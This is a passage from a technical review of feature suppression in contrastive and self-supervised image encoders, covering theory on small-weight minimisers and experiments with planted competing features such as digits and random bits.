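Now suppose that the augmentation leaves both features intact, so $b=0$, and that the background varies more than the object, with $a=4$ for the background and $a=1$ for the object. Both features have $r=1$, so the loss is $-1$ whichever one the encoder keeps. The colour and shape encoders in Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 1 also have equal loss.

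Since $w^2=1/a$ when $b=0$, keeping the background takes a squared weight of 1/4, while keeping the object takes 1. Training that tends towards small weights will therefore favour the background. This preference depends on scale rather than information. Multiplying the object's values by three would raise its variance to 9, and the smallest weights would then keep the object, though the photographs would contain the same information.

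Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, prove a general version of this result. In their model (with all feature averages set to zero), an input is

$$x = y\,\phi_1v_1+y_{\mathrm{sub}}\,\phi_2v_2+\rho\,\phi_kv_k+\xi$$

where the $v$'s are perpendicular directions of length one, the $\phi$'s are feature strengths, and $y$, $y_{\mathrm{sub}}$ and $\rho$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In their example, $y$ makes the animal a dog or a cat, $y_{\mathrm{sub}}$ makes it fluffy or not, and the third term is a background feature, such as grass or forest. Each image gets one such irrelevant feature, picked at random from $K-2$ possibilities. The noise $\xi$ points along one randomly picked input direction. The augmentation keeps all the features and redraws only the noise.

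In this theoretical model, the dataset contains every combination of class, subclass and background equally often. Grass is as common behind cats as behind dogs, so the background doesn't help predict the class and isn't a shortcut in the usual sense. Any suppression of the class feature therefore comes from the learner, and removing correlations from the data could not prevent it.

Theorem 5.1 applies to a linear encoder with $p$ outputs, where $p\le K$. It involves the list

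$$1,\;\;\phi_1^2,\;\;\phi_2^2,\;\;\frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\;\dots,\;\frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}$$

The 1 stands for a constant input, which the encoder uses for its offset, and the other entries are the variances of the features. An irrelevant feature's variance is divided by $K-2$ because the feature appears in only $1/(K-2)$ of the images. If the class variance $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest entries, then with high probability some encoder that minimises the loss uses the class feature, but the minimiser with the smallest weights ignores it completely. The probability approaches 1 when the number of input dimensions $d$ is much larger than $n^2m^2$, where $n$ is the number of images and $m$ the number of views of each. The noise must also be small relative to the total number of views.

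The proof follows the same reasoning as the tie above. Because the augmentation leaves every feature intact, an encoder reaches the minimum with any choice of $p$ features. Keeping a feature of variance $\lambda$ requires a squared weight of about $1/\lambda$, so the weights are smallest when the encoder keeps the $p$ features with the largest variances. Take $K=4$ and $p=4$, with $\phi_1=0.8$, $\phi_2=1$ and two irrelevant features of strength 1.2. The variances are 1, 0.64, 1, 0.72 and 0.72, so the encoder with the smallest weights drops the class, whose variance is 0.64. If one of the irrelevant features had strength 1, its variance would be 0.5, and the encoder would drop that feature instead.

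Xue and colleagues checked this by training linear encoders with gradient descent. They set $\phi_1=0.8$ and gave the encoder one output too few to represent every feature. They made all the other features stronger than the class feature except for one irrelevant feature, whose strength they gradually raised from a low value. Once that feature's variance passed 0.64, the trained weights no longer aligned with the class feature. When the two variances were equal, the weights could align with either feature.

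### When more outputs don't help

With $K+1$ outputs, the encoder has room for every feature, and Theorem 5.1 no longer applies. Xue and colleagues' Theorem 5.4 describes a kind of suppression that persists however many outputs the encoder has. It changes two conditions: the number of possible irrelevant features must grow faster than $n^2$, and the augmentation must disturb the class and subclass features with random Gaussian noise while leaving the irrelevant features unchanged. The augmentation also changes the noise part of the input only weakly. Under these conditions, the minimiser with the smallest weights again ignores the class feature, with probability approaching 1.

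The first condition is an instance of the birthday problem. If there are far more than $n^2$ possible backgrounds, the $n$ training images will almost certainly all have different ones. The background alone then identifies each image in all its views, so the class feature, which now varies from view to view, doesn't help tell the images apart. In the two-feature example, a second output did keep the disturbed object, but there the background couldn't identify every photograph.

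For 1,000 images, this condition requires well over a million possible irrelevant features, and the theorem eventually stops applying if images are added while the number of backgrounds stays fixed. The supporting lemma also assumes at least as many outputs as original images, so the theorem leaves a gap between small encoders and very large ones. In practice, the theorem still implies that enlarging the encoder may not be enough if an augmentation alters what the developer cares about but leaves intact something that identifies each image.

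### The same pattern in deep networks

All these theorems concern linear encoders. To test whether deep networks show the same pattern, Xue and colleagues added a channel to MNIST images that encoded a random integer, unrelated to the digit, and left that channel unchanged during augmentation. With more random bits, more images could be distinguished by their integers. For a given output size, a five-layer convolutional network learned less about the digits as the number of bits rose. Larger outputs helped, except at 15 bits, which Xue and colleagues interpret as a case of Theorem 5.4.

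They ran a similar test with ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, using two random bits for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. They varied the network's width $w$, which sets the number of filters in every layer and makes the representation $8w$ numbers long. The table gives the accuracy of a linear readout on the fine categories (ten for CIFAR-10, a hundred for CIFAR-100) and on broader groups, which for CIFAR-10 appear to be vehicles and animals:

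| Width | CIFAR-10, fine | CIFAR-10, broad | CIFAR-100, fine | CIFAR-100, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 23.5% |
| 64 | 72.0% | 96.8% | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 76.7% | 97.7% | 38.5% | 57.4% |

This agrees with the theory, but a wider network is also more powerful. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the team kept the width at 4 and made only the last block 16 times wider. The representation then had 512 numbers, as many as in the network of width 64, but the fine accuracy was 58.1% instead of 72.0%. So about 24 of the 38 points gained between widths 4 and 64 can come from the last block, and the earlier layers account for the rest. Even the 24 points may not all come from weaker suppression, because a longer representation generally helps a linear readout. Comparing these networks with the same ones trained without the random bits would have helped to separate the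 two effects.

Their results also show that network size wasn't the only constraint. Unsupervised training on MNIST with random bits gave 61.2% accuracy, and adding a loss term that pulls together images of the same digit raised it to 79.4%. The network could learn the digit features, but the unsupervised objective did too little to favor them.

### Does gradient descent find the smallest weights?

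Theorems 5.1 and 5.4 describe the minimiser with the smallest weights. They predict what a trained encoder will do only if gradient descent finds that minimiser or something close to it. Xue and colleagues conjecture that it does because of its simplicity bias, a tendency towards simple solutions, and they support this conjecture with experiments.

Some evidence comes from supervised contrastive learning, which treats any two images of the same class as a matching pair. In a linear model, some minimisers of this loss retain the difference between subclasses, but the one with the smallest weights does not. Gradient descent provably learns the subclass feature early in training if that feature has a large enough nonzero average. In simulations it then unlearned the feature, though the proof does not cover this phase. ResNet-18 behaved similarly on CIFAR-100 when trained with only the broad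 labels. Its accuracy on the fine categories rose for about 200 epochs, reaching around 80% in some categories, and then fell.

The two-feature example shows how a learner can acquire a feature and then lose it. If $V$ is the variance of the output, gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at the rate

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=4w_j\big(a_j-V(a_j+b_j)\big)$$

With $a=1$, the weights on the object and the background start out tiny and equal, and they grow at the same pace at first because $V$ is close to zero. When $V$ passes 0.5, the object's weight starts to shrink, while the background's keeps growing until $V$ reaches 0.8. By the end of training, the encoder no longer uses the object. Stopping training early would give an encoder that uses both features.

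The general question is older than contrastive learning. The spectral loss can be rewritten as the squared error between a table of which inputs belong together and an approximation built from $W^\top W$. Minimising it is therefore a matrix factorisation problem, and researchers disagree about which solution gradient descent favours in such problems. According to Xue and colleagues, Gunasekar and colleagues found in 2017 that under certain conditions it reaches the solution with the smallest norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. Later papers suggested that in deeper networks it may instead favour low rank, meaning few independent directions. *Implicit Bias via Spectral Neural Networks and Non-linear Matrix Sensing* (2024) describes the same dispute.

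Every minimiser in Theorem 5.1 uses exactly $p$ independent directions, so all of them have the same rank. A preference for low rank alone would therefore not determine whether the learner represents the class or the background. The theorem's prediction about feature suppression depends on a preference for small weights.

For one linear model, the answer is known. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved the training of a simplified Barlow Twins exactly. Their loss is

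$$\mathcal{L}=\|W\Gamma W^\top-I\|^2$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how each pair of input features varies together across two views and $I$ is the identity matrix. For independent features, $\Gamma$ simply contains the shared variances $a_j$. Many weight matrices bring this loss to zero, and Simon and colleagues prove that the smallest of them are those that use the directions with the largest eigenvalues of $\Gamma$. They also show that gradient descent from small initial weights follows a path towards these solutions. It learns one direction at a time, and direction $j$, with eigenvalue $\gamma_j$ and initial strength $s_j(0)$, emerges at about

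$$\tau_j=\frac{-\log(s_j^2(0)\,\gamma_j)}{8\gamma_j}$$

When augmentation leaves every feature intact, this loss equals the spectral contrastive loss plus a constant, so the result applies directly to the tie between $a=4$ and $a=1$. With both weights starting at 0.001, the background emerges at time 0.39, while the object would not emerge until 1.73. If there is only one output, the background takes it up before then, so the object's weight grows to only about 0.005 and the encoder ends up very close to the solution with the smallest weights.

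This outcome requires small initial weights. If both weights start at 0.1, the object's weight ends at about 0.15 and the background's at 0.49. If both start at 1, training shrinks the background's weight faster than the object's, and the object ends up accounting for about 57% of the output's variance. All three runs use the same data and reach the same loss, but the initial weights determine which feature dominates the representation.

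Simon and colleagues' simplified loss depends on $a_j$ but not on $b_j$, so it doesn't distinguish between the original object and background, which both have $a=1$. The standard Barlow Twins loss divides by the spread of each output, so with one output it equals $(1-r)^2$. This is 0.25 for the object and 0.04 for the background, so the standard loss favours the background, as the contrastive loss does.

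The team extended the theory to infinitely wide networks and then trained ordinary ResNets with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg, another method that matches views. With all three, the representation gained dimensions one at a time, and the loss dropped at each step. The steps were clearest with small initial weights but remained visible in realistic configurations. This supports sequential learning, though it doesn't establish that deep networks acquire features in the order of their shared variance. The loss flattens between steps when training passes near saddle points, which fits the padded solutions of Li and colleagues, which hold too little information and are hard to leave. An encoder may therefore lack a feature simply because training ended before the encoder could learn it. *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks* (2024) bounds how quickly the linear model converges,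 and the lower bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue.

Other theoretical work suggests that variance alone doesn't determine which features a nonlinear model learns. In the contrastive model of *Training Dynamics of Nonlinear Contrastive Learning Model in the High Dimensional Limit* (2024), a feature's second moment, the average of its square, determines whether training can learn it at all. The higher moments, which describe the shape of the feature's distribution, affect how likely training is to select it by changing the range of starting points that lead to it. Two features with the same variance can therefore differ in how likely the model is to learn them.

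*Whence the Voice?* (2026) has a related theorem about a model that learns to locate sounds in video without labels. If two things make a noise at once, the one whose sound and image match better at the start of training suppresses the other. The effect is stronger than in ordinary contrastive learning because a filter concentrates on the best-matching region of the image, which cuts off most of the learning signal from the weaker source. The paper presents this result as an instance of Xue and colleagues' finding, which it describes as a preference of gradient descent for features with a high signal-to-noise ratio. That description goes beyond Xue and colleagues' suppression theorems, which concern the smallest minimiser, not the path of training.

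### What counts as simple

In Theorem 5.1, a simple solution is one with small weights, which correspond to high variance. Researchers who study supervised networks usually judge simplicity by something closer to the complexity of the pattern. The standard demonstration that these networks prefer simple patterns is the MNIST-CIFAR experiment of Shah and colleagues (2020), which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. The images were collages of a digit and a photograph. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not change this.

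The preference can be avoided, however. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports a way to get networks to use the photograph. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* concludes from its experiments with activation functions that gradient descent does not inevitably produce the bias, but it also reports that the networks came to rely mostly on the simple features after enough training steps.

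*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) makes the idea of simplicity more precise by treating supervised learning as compression. A learner prefers the rule that needs the fewest total bits to describe the rule and correct its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while a core feature takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The core feature takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per example, so the learner switches from the shortcut to the core feature once it has more than 2,250 examples.

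On this account, enlarging the dataset can stop a learner from relying on shortcuts, which counts against the view that the learner matters more than the data. But if the shortcut predicts every training label, as the digits do in MNIST-CIFAR, the complex feature can't predict the labels any better, and no amount of similar data will help. Kasetty and colleagues also predict the opposite problem, where more data leads a learner to pick up complex but unreliable cues from the environment. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

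It is uncertain how much of this applies to unsupervised learning. A supervised learner can stop learning features once one predicts the label, but an encoder with spare outputs can still lower a contrastive loss by adding a second feature. That feature may not be the useful one. HaoChen and Ma point out that when an architecture can express only some functions, a larger representation may fill up with the wrong features and still omit the right ones.

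### Reconstruction favours whatever varies most

An autoencoder's preference is easier to predict, since a linear autoencoder keeps the directions of greatest pixel variance, whatever they depict. This can harm a downstream model if the information it needs lies in directions of low variance.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this on TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs. They sorted the directions in pixel space by variance and made two filtered copies of the dataset, one containing only the top directions and the other only the bottom ones, then trained and tested a ResNet on each. Accuracy was 45% with the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which held only 20%. The copies must have overlapped, since these shares of the variance add up to more than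 100%, but the bottom directions were still more useful for recognition despite holding much less of the variance.

The bottom directions did not have this advantage on datasets without backgrounds. Balestriero and LeCun also calculated, for seven datasets, how much of the label information lies in the top directions. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification agreed well even when the representation was only a fifth as large as the input. The agreement was worse for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 than for the ten of CIFAR-10. For TinyImagenet, agreement rose only in proportion to the size of the representation, so full agreement required as many outputs as pixels.

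An autoencoder also learns the low-variance directions last, and in natural images the variance falls exponentially from one direction to the next. The linear theory predicts this order, and Balestriero and LeCun also observed it in convolutional and fully connected autoencoders. An autoencoder can therefore produce convincing reconstructions long before its representation is useful for recognition. They suggest that this is why masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image, are still improving on ImageNet after 1,600 passes through the data.

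A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a useful representation either. The team trained pairs of ResNet-34 autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and gave one of each pair an extra training signal from the labels. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The low-variance directions hardly affect the error, so an encoder can reach nearly the same error whether it keeps or loses the information that separates a fish from a truck.

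These results show where the class information is, but they don't identify a particular shortcut. Their theory also covers nonlinear networks only partly. The linear analysis holds throughout training if the decoder is linear, but only at the start if the decoder is nonlinear. In the solvable high-dimensional model of 2026, nonlinear autoencoders find structure that linear ones miss, which is a reason not to extend the linear result too far.

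Changing the task can shift the preference, though not every change does. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to reconstruct the clean one. If the corruption is Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every pixel, keeping a direction of variance $a$ reduces the error by $a^2/(a+\sigma^2)$, which increases with $a$, so the order of preference stays the same. Balestriero and LeCun prove that in the linear setting such noise has no effect on a later classifier, whatever the classification task.

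Hiding parts of the image changes the order, and for masked autoencoders it raised ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. The benefit depends on the dataset and the size of the hidden patches. In the linear analysis, masking improved the agreement between reconstruction and classification for CIFAR-100, but for a set of Arabic digits, where the agreement was already good, hiding anything larger than single pixels made it worse. Without labels, a developer can calculate whether a given kind of corruption will change how useful the representation is, but not whether it will make the representation more useful.

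## Experiments with planted competing features

Nobody can list every feature in a photograph, so it is hard to check what an encoder trained on ordinary images has left out. Researchers therefore add a feature whose strength they control, such as a handwritten digit, to every training image. They train an encoder on these images without labels, freeze it, and fit one linear readout for the original content and another for the planted feature. If the readout for the original content gets worse as the planted feature gets stronger, the two are competing.

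Readout accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. Training a readout on a network with random weights shows how accurate it can be before the encoder has learned anything. A supervised network trained on the same images shows whether the architecture could have learned the feature.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, turn the linear readout into a definition. For a target feature $h$ with mean zero, the readout error of an encoder $f$ is

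$$e(f)=\inf_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\{h(X)-a\cdot(f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X))\}^2\big]$$

and they count any error above zero as suppression. By this standard almost every real encoder suppresses something, so the size of the error matters more than whether it is exactly zero. The error can also be positive when the representation fully determines the feature, but not in a linear way. A failed linear readout therefore doesn't establish suppression in Robinson and colleagues' stricter sense, which rules out recovery by any kind of readout.

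### Shortcuts that researchers found by accident

Before contrastive learning became common, researchers trained encoders on hand-designed puzzles called pretext tasks, such as solving a jigsaw made from a photograph or filling in a missing patch. In 2015, Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network to predict where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another, which ought to require some knowledge of objects. The network instead learned to use the colour fringes that appear because a camera lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts. These fringes vary with distance from the centre of the picture, so they indicate where a patch came from. The team had to remove colour information from the patches to prevent this.

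In 2020, Minderer and colleagues automated the removal of shortcuts by training a second network to alter the images so that the pretext task became harder. This method can remove a cue that nobody has identified. Robinson and colleagues point out that such methods alter pixels and so mainly affect low-level features.

The colour fringes show that a network can solve a task in a way its designers did not intend. But the fringes were already in the photographs, so we can't use this case to determine how strong a cue has to be before it displaces other features.

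### Digits, bigger digits and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three datasets with planted competing features. For DigitOnImageNet, they copied a handwritten MNIST digit onto nine fixed places in each ImageNet photograph before augmentation, so both views of a photograph contained the digit. They then varied how many different digit images they used across the dataset. If every photograph has the same digit image, the digit doesn't help match views, but with thousands of different images, the digit nearly identifies the photograph.

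As the number of different digits grew, the SimCLR encoder's readout accuracy for digits rose and its accuracy for ImageNet classes fell steeply. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely affected this trade-off. The number of different digits hardly affected a supervised ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs with ImageNet labels, so the objects were still recognisable.

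The second dataset, a version of MultiDigits, has two digits on a canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One digit always measures 20 × 20, and the other ranges from that size up to 80 × 80. The table gives the readout accuracy for the *smaller* digit, using ResNet-18 encoders:

| Size of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, $\tau=0.05$ | SimCLR, $\tau=0.2$ | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
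| 40 × 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 70 × 70 | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| 80 × 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

SimCLR's accuracy on the larger digit never fell below 97.7%. The small digit stayed the same throughout while the larger one varied. Chen, Luo and Li also fitted and tested the readouts on canvases with a single digit, so the larger digit couldn't interfere with classification. The encoder hadn't learned to represent small digits much better than an untrained network does.

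Having several objects in a picture isn't enough to cause this. In a related experiment, the training images contained up to eight digits of equal size, and the readout accuracy stayed at about 99%.

In RandBit, the third dataset, each image has extra channels that encode a random integer. Each bit has its own channel, with the same value at every pixel, and augmentation leaves these channels unchanged. Xue and colleagues later added the same kind of channels to images to test their theorems.

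On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced the readout to the level expected if the encoder ignored the colour channels completely, and the same decline appeared on MNIST and ImageNet. So few bits suffice because each added bit halves the number of images in a batch that are expected to share a given image's integer. In a batch of 512 images, a 5-bit integer has 32 possible values, so about 16 other images share the value of any given image, and the encoder needs something else to tell them apart. A 10-bit integer has 1,024 possible values, so on average only 0.5 other images share it, and the encoder can nearly always find the right partner from the integer alone.

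Doubling the batch size cancels out only one bit. Chen, Luo and Li calculate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. They also trained networks on images that contained nothing but random bits, using only the spread term of the loss. This term stopped improving after a few bits, which suggests that once an encoder has learned the bits, it can gain little from learning anything else.

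They then tried to remove the effect by changing the loss. They kept an alignment term and tried several versions of the spread term, including some that push the outputs towards a cube or a normal distribution instead of a sphere. On unmodified ImageNet, five versions of the loss gave readout accuracies between 70.8% and 71.3% after 800 epochs with a three-layer projection head and a batch size of 1,024. On RandBit, none of the variants prevented suppression, and neither did larger batches or a memory of earlier negatives. Lowering the temperature or giving the spread term more weight helped slightly on CIFAR-10, but worsened results when there were no extra bits.

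### Making the matching task harder

In MultiDigits, the lower temperature protected the small digit until its competitor was much larger. Robinson and colleagues studied this kind of effect on two datasets. Trifeature contains 100,000 images of objects that vary independently in colour, shape and texture, with ten values for each. STL-digits overlays nine copies of an MNIST digit on each photograph from STL10, which has ten object classes. They trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR and left out the colour augmentations for Trifeature, because these would have destroyed the colour feature.

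They made matching harder by lowering the temperature $\tau$ and by sampling more of the negatives that the encoder already represents as similar to the positive pair. When the task was easy, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Making it harder improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. On STL-digits, a harder task likewise improved object recognition but worsened digit recognition. One would expect these results from their proposition about features shared by a whole batch.

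Colour was already easy to read out from an untrained encoder, so the features that did best under easy matching were partly available before training. Training could also remove information. When matching was too easy on STL-digits, the readout for objects was worse after training than before.

Robinson and colleagues also compared the contrastive loss with the readout errors, using 33 encoders for Trifeature and 7 for STL-digits. A lower loss went with better readout of colour and digits but worse readout of shape, texture and objects. However, these are the same encoders as in the experiments on difficulty, and the team computed every loss at $\tau=0.5$. This favoured encoders trained at that temperature with ordinary negatives, because they had optimised exactly this quantity. The correlation therefore shows that an encoder with a lower loss can have worse shape readout, but not that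 lowering the loss within a single training run would make shape readout worse.

The trade-off looks less regular in a later study. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained SimCLR at three temperatures on Trifeature and on two other datasets. CIFAR-MNIST adds a random digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth channel. The other dataset consists of real photographs of celebrities, which the team resampled so that hair colour, smiling and gender were independent of each other. The linear readouts had these accuracies:

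| Feature | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.25$ | $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature: shape | 66% | 81% | 44% |
| Trifeature: texture | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| Trifeature: colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-MNIST: photograph | 29% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-MNIST: digit | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Faces: black hair | 84% | 58% | 57% |
| Faces: smiling | 75% | 63% | 63% |
| Faces: gender | 94% | 72% | 71% |

Encoders learned shape best at the middle temperature, with no loss in colour at any temperature. They learned all three facial features best at the lowest temperature, so there was no trade-off among the features measured. Temperature affects what an encoder learns, but whether a developer should raise or lower it depends on the data.

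Zhang and colleagues also compared SimCLR with MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, which keeps a queue of earlier negatives and a slowly changing copy of the encoder. On CIFAR-MNIST, MoCo-v2 reached 77% accuracy on the photographs and SimCLR 10%, which is no better than guessing. For shape on Trifeature, MoCo-v2 reached 85% and SimCLR 44%. The SimCLR figures in this comparison match those for $\tau=0.5$, its worst temperature for shape. At $\tau=0.25$ the gap in shape shrinks to four points, so much of that gap may come from the temperature rather than the method. The gap on CIFAR-MNIST stays large, because SimCLR's best result for the photographs was 29%.

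### When the background suppresses the digit

In the experiments of Chen, Luo and Li and of Robinson and colleagues, digits suppressed objects, which might suggest that digits are easier to learn. Li and colleagues found the opposite with Colorful-Moving-MNIST, where each image contains one MNIST digit on top of an STL-10 object. The table gives readout accuracies from frozen encoders for the unsupervised methods, and the results of networks trained with labels for comparison:

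| Training | Digit | Background object |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 47.3% |
| MoCo | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| BYOL | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Contrastive learning plus inpainting | 88.3% | 46.5% |
| Supervised, digit labels only | 96.1% | 11.4% |
| Supervised, background labels only | 12.9% | 56.7% |
| Supervised, both sets of labels | 93.0% | 54.5% |

STL-digits and Colorful-Moving-MNIST combine the same two sources, but the digit suppresses the object in STL-digits, while the object suppresses the digit in Colorful-Moving-MNIST. The layout is probably a reason. STL-digits spreads nine copies of the digit over the image, so almost any crop contains one. The single digit in Colorful-Moving-MNIST can easily fall outside a crop, and then it doesn't help to match the two views. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on how much of the image it occupies and whether it survives the augmentations.

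Suppression also occurs in supervised learning, where a network trained only on background labels was nearly useless for recognizing digits. But a developer who has both sets of labels can train the network on both, and it then learns both features. The SimCLR encoder also had enough capacity for both, since doubling its representation from 512 to 1,024 numbers left the digit accuracy at about 16%.

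Adding an inpainting task, in which the network fills in hidden patches, raised digit accuracy by more than 70 points and lowered background accuracy by about 2 points. The contrastive part used the same training scheme as MoCo. This is strong evidence that the change in objective caused the difference, because the images and the type of encoder stayed the same. However, the comparison doesn't quite isolate the loss, because Li and colleagues trained on inpainting alone before adding the contrastive task, which meant the contrastive training also started from different weights.

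Fine-tuning the whole SimCLR encoder on the digit labels, instead of training only a linear classifier on top of it, reversed the damage and brought digit accuracy to 92.4%. An encoder's bias toward certain features is less of a problem for someone who can fine-tune it on good labels than for someone who uses it frozen.

### Learners that don't need negatives

Most planted-feature experiments use contrastive methods with explicit negatives, but the effect does not require them. BYOL, which uses no negatives, trains two networks to give matching outputs for two views of an image. It did as badly as SimCLR on the digits of Colorful-Moving-MNIST, and Chen, Luo and Li report that it also suffered from suppression in preliminary tests on RandBit. SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL all reward features that two views share.

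Learners that reconstruct the image were less vulnerable. On RandBit with MNIST, the extra bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder of the same size, which learns to reconstruct its input from a compressed random code. An encoder that stored only the bits would reconstruct the digit badly, so the loss would still push it to encode the rest of the image.

Li and colleagues give related results for unmodified ImageNet photographs, where colour is the naturally occurring competing feature. Removing colour distortion from the augmentations reduced SimCLR's accuracy from 67.9% to 45.7% and MoCo's from 71.1% to 60.4%. The same change barely affected a learner trained only on inpainting, which went from 43.7% to 43.5%. With random crops as the only augmentation, the inpainting learner did slightly better than SimCLR, at 42.7% against 40.3%. Although its accuracy depended little on the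 augmentations, both contrastive methods were far more accurate under their normal settings.

The inpainting network is also older and weaker than today's masked autoencoders, which might respond differently to a planted feature. Work on suppression still centres on contrastive learning. Wu and colleagues (2026) use SimCLR as the main baseline for a method that increases the variation between images relative to that between views of one image. They report that the method did better than the baselines in simulations designed to cause suppression.

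### Planting features in images and captions

In image-text training, the two views are a picture and its caption, and a caption mentions only part of what the picture contains. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture with two captions, one mentioning "a couple of boats and a red car" and the other mentioning the boats and a car on a street. The picture's single representation has to match both captions. If the representation encodes that the car is red, it matches the second caption less well. The loss therefore favours what all the captions share, even if the details in a single caption are relevant.

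The researchers added matching identifiers to images and captions from Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two datasets with five captions per image. The identifiers had no meaning but made it easy to find the right pair. The team then trained a small model, VSE++, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP. Despite CLIP's pretraining, both models came to rely mainly on the identifiers and captured less of the other information that images and captions share. Two repair methods, including implicit feature modification, recovered only part of the lost performance.

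The identifiers pick out individual pairs, but CLIP has done comparatively well with shortcuts that go with a whole class. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features (2022)* describes an experiment on images watermarked with label-related symbols. A supervised convolutional network failed completely when the symbols were manipulated, and further training on clean images did not fix this. CLIP was more robust, but even after fine-tuning it failed on almost half of the manipulated images. One plausible reason is that a supervised classifier can predict the label from the symbol alone, while CLIP has to find one caption among many, and a symbol shared by a whole class isn't enough for that. This result counts against any general claim that training without class labels makes a model more prone to shortcuts.

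Zhang and colleagues also tested an unmodified CLIP model on MMVP, a benchmark in which the model matches similar-looking pictures with statements such as "a rabbit facing left" and "a rabbit facing right". The model averaged 20% accuracy across nine kinds of difference between the pictures. It scored 40% on colour and appearance but only 6.7% on counting and on the position of objects. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as severe feature suppression.

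MMVP is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted features. It consists of pictures that CLIP represents as very similar although they differ in meaning, so a low score was likely and doesn't indicate how often CLIP fails on ordinary pictures. All nine scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 15 items. Because nobody controlled the training data, the low scores could be due to a competing feature or to captions that rarely mention details such as which way a rabbit is facing.

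### Separating the learner from the data

Planted-feature experiments are useful because the researcher can keep the images fixed and change the learner. In RandBit, the integers are random and unrelated to the class, so there is no misleading correlation to remove by balancing the data. Contrastive methods still lost the image content, while a variational autoencoder kept most of it. This result and the effect of adding inpainting on Colorful-Moving-MNIST are good evidence that the objective can cause suppression.

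In these experiments, changing the images while keeping the learner fixed has effects just as large as changing the learner, so the results are not evidence that the learner matters more than the data. At $\tau=0.2$, enlarging one digit from 40 × 40 to 60 × 60 reduced SimCLR's accuracy on the other from 98.3% to 24.9%. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume (2026)*, a study of audio embeddings, criticises earlier work for treating suppression as a flaw of the loss or the sampling method on a fixed dataset. It varies the training corpus and concludes that the structure of the corpus is what matters, and that simply adding more data with explicit captions fails. Comparing the effects of the learner and the data requires varying both in one experiment, over ranges that developers would meet in practice, because a study that varies only one of them can find only the effects of that one.

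Most of the experiments also don't produce a Clever Hans effect, in which a downstream classifier is right for the wrong reason. The random bits don't predict the class, so using them doesn't help a readout predict it, and the readout fails because the representation lacks the core feature. A Clever Hans effect requires a planted feature that correlates with the label, as in the watermarking study.

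The images are artificial as well, as Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge. Few natural features have the same value at every pixel and escape every augmentation, so the number of bits that disabled SimCLR can't be carried over to photographs. Results on ordinary faces suggest that a milder version of the problem does occur. On FairFace, a dataset of faces with labels for age, gender and ethnicity, Li and colleagues compared linear readouts of frozen encoders with a network trained on all three sets of labels:

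| Training | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 44.5% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
| Contrastive learning plus inpainting | 50.0% | 87.2% | 61.2% |
| Supervised on all three | 54.8% | 91.9% | 68.8% |

They conclude that ethnicity partly suppresses the other two features. MoCo trails the supervised network by about 7 points on ethnicity, 10 on age and 13 on gender. Those gaps alone would not prove competition, because age and gender might just be harder to learn without labels. But adding inpainting on the same faces narrowed the age and gender gaps considerably and left the ethnicity gap almost unchanged. The contrastive objective had therefore missed information about age and gender that an encoder could learn from these images without labels.

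## Pretrained image models: what they compare and how their classifiers fail

Researchers trained their own encoders for the experiments with digits and random bits, but Kauffmann and colleagues examined four that other developers had already released: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and PubMedCLIP, which is CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Ordinary photographs have no deliberately added feature to look for, so the team first needed a way to find which parts of two images make their representations similar.

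### Splitting a similarity into pairs of patches

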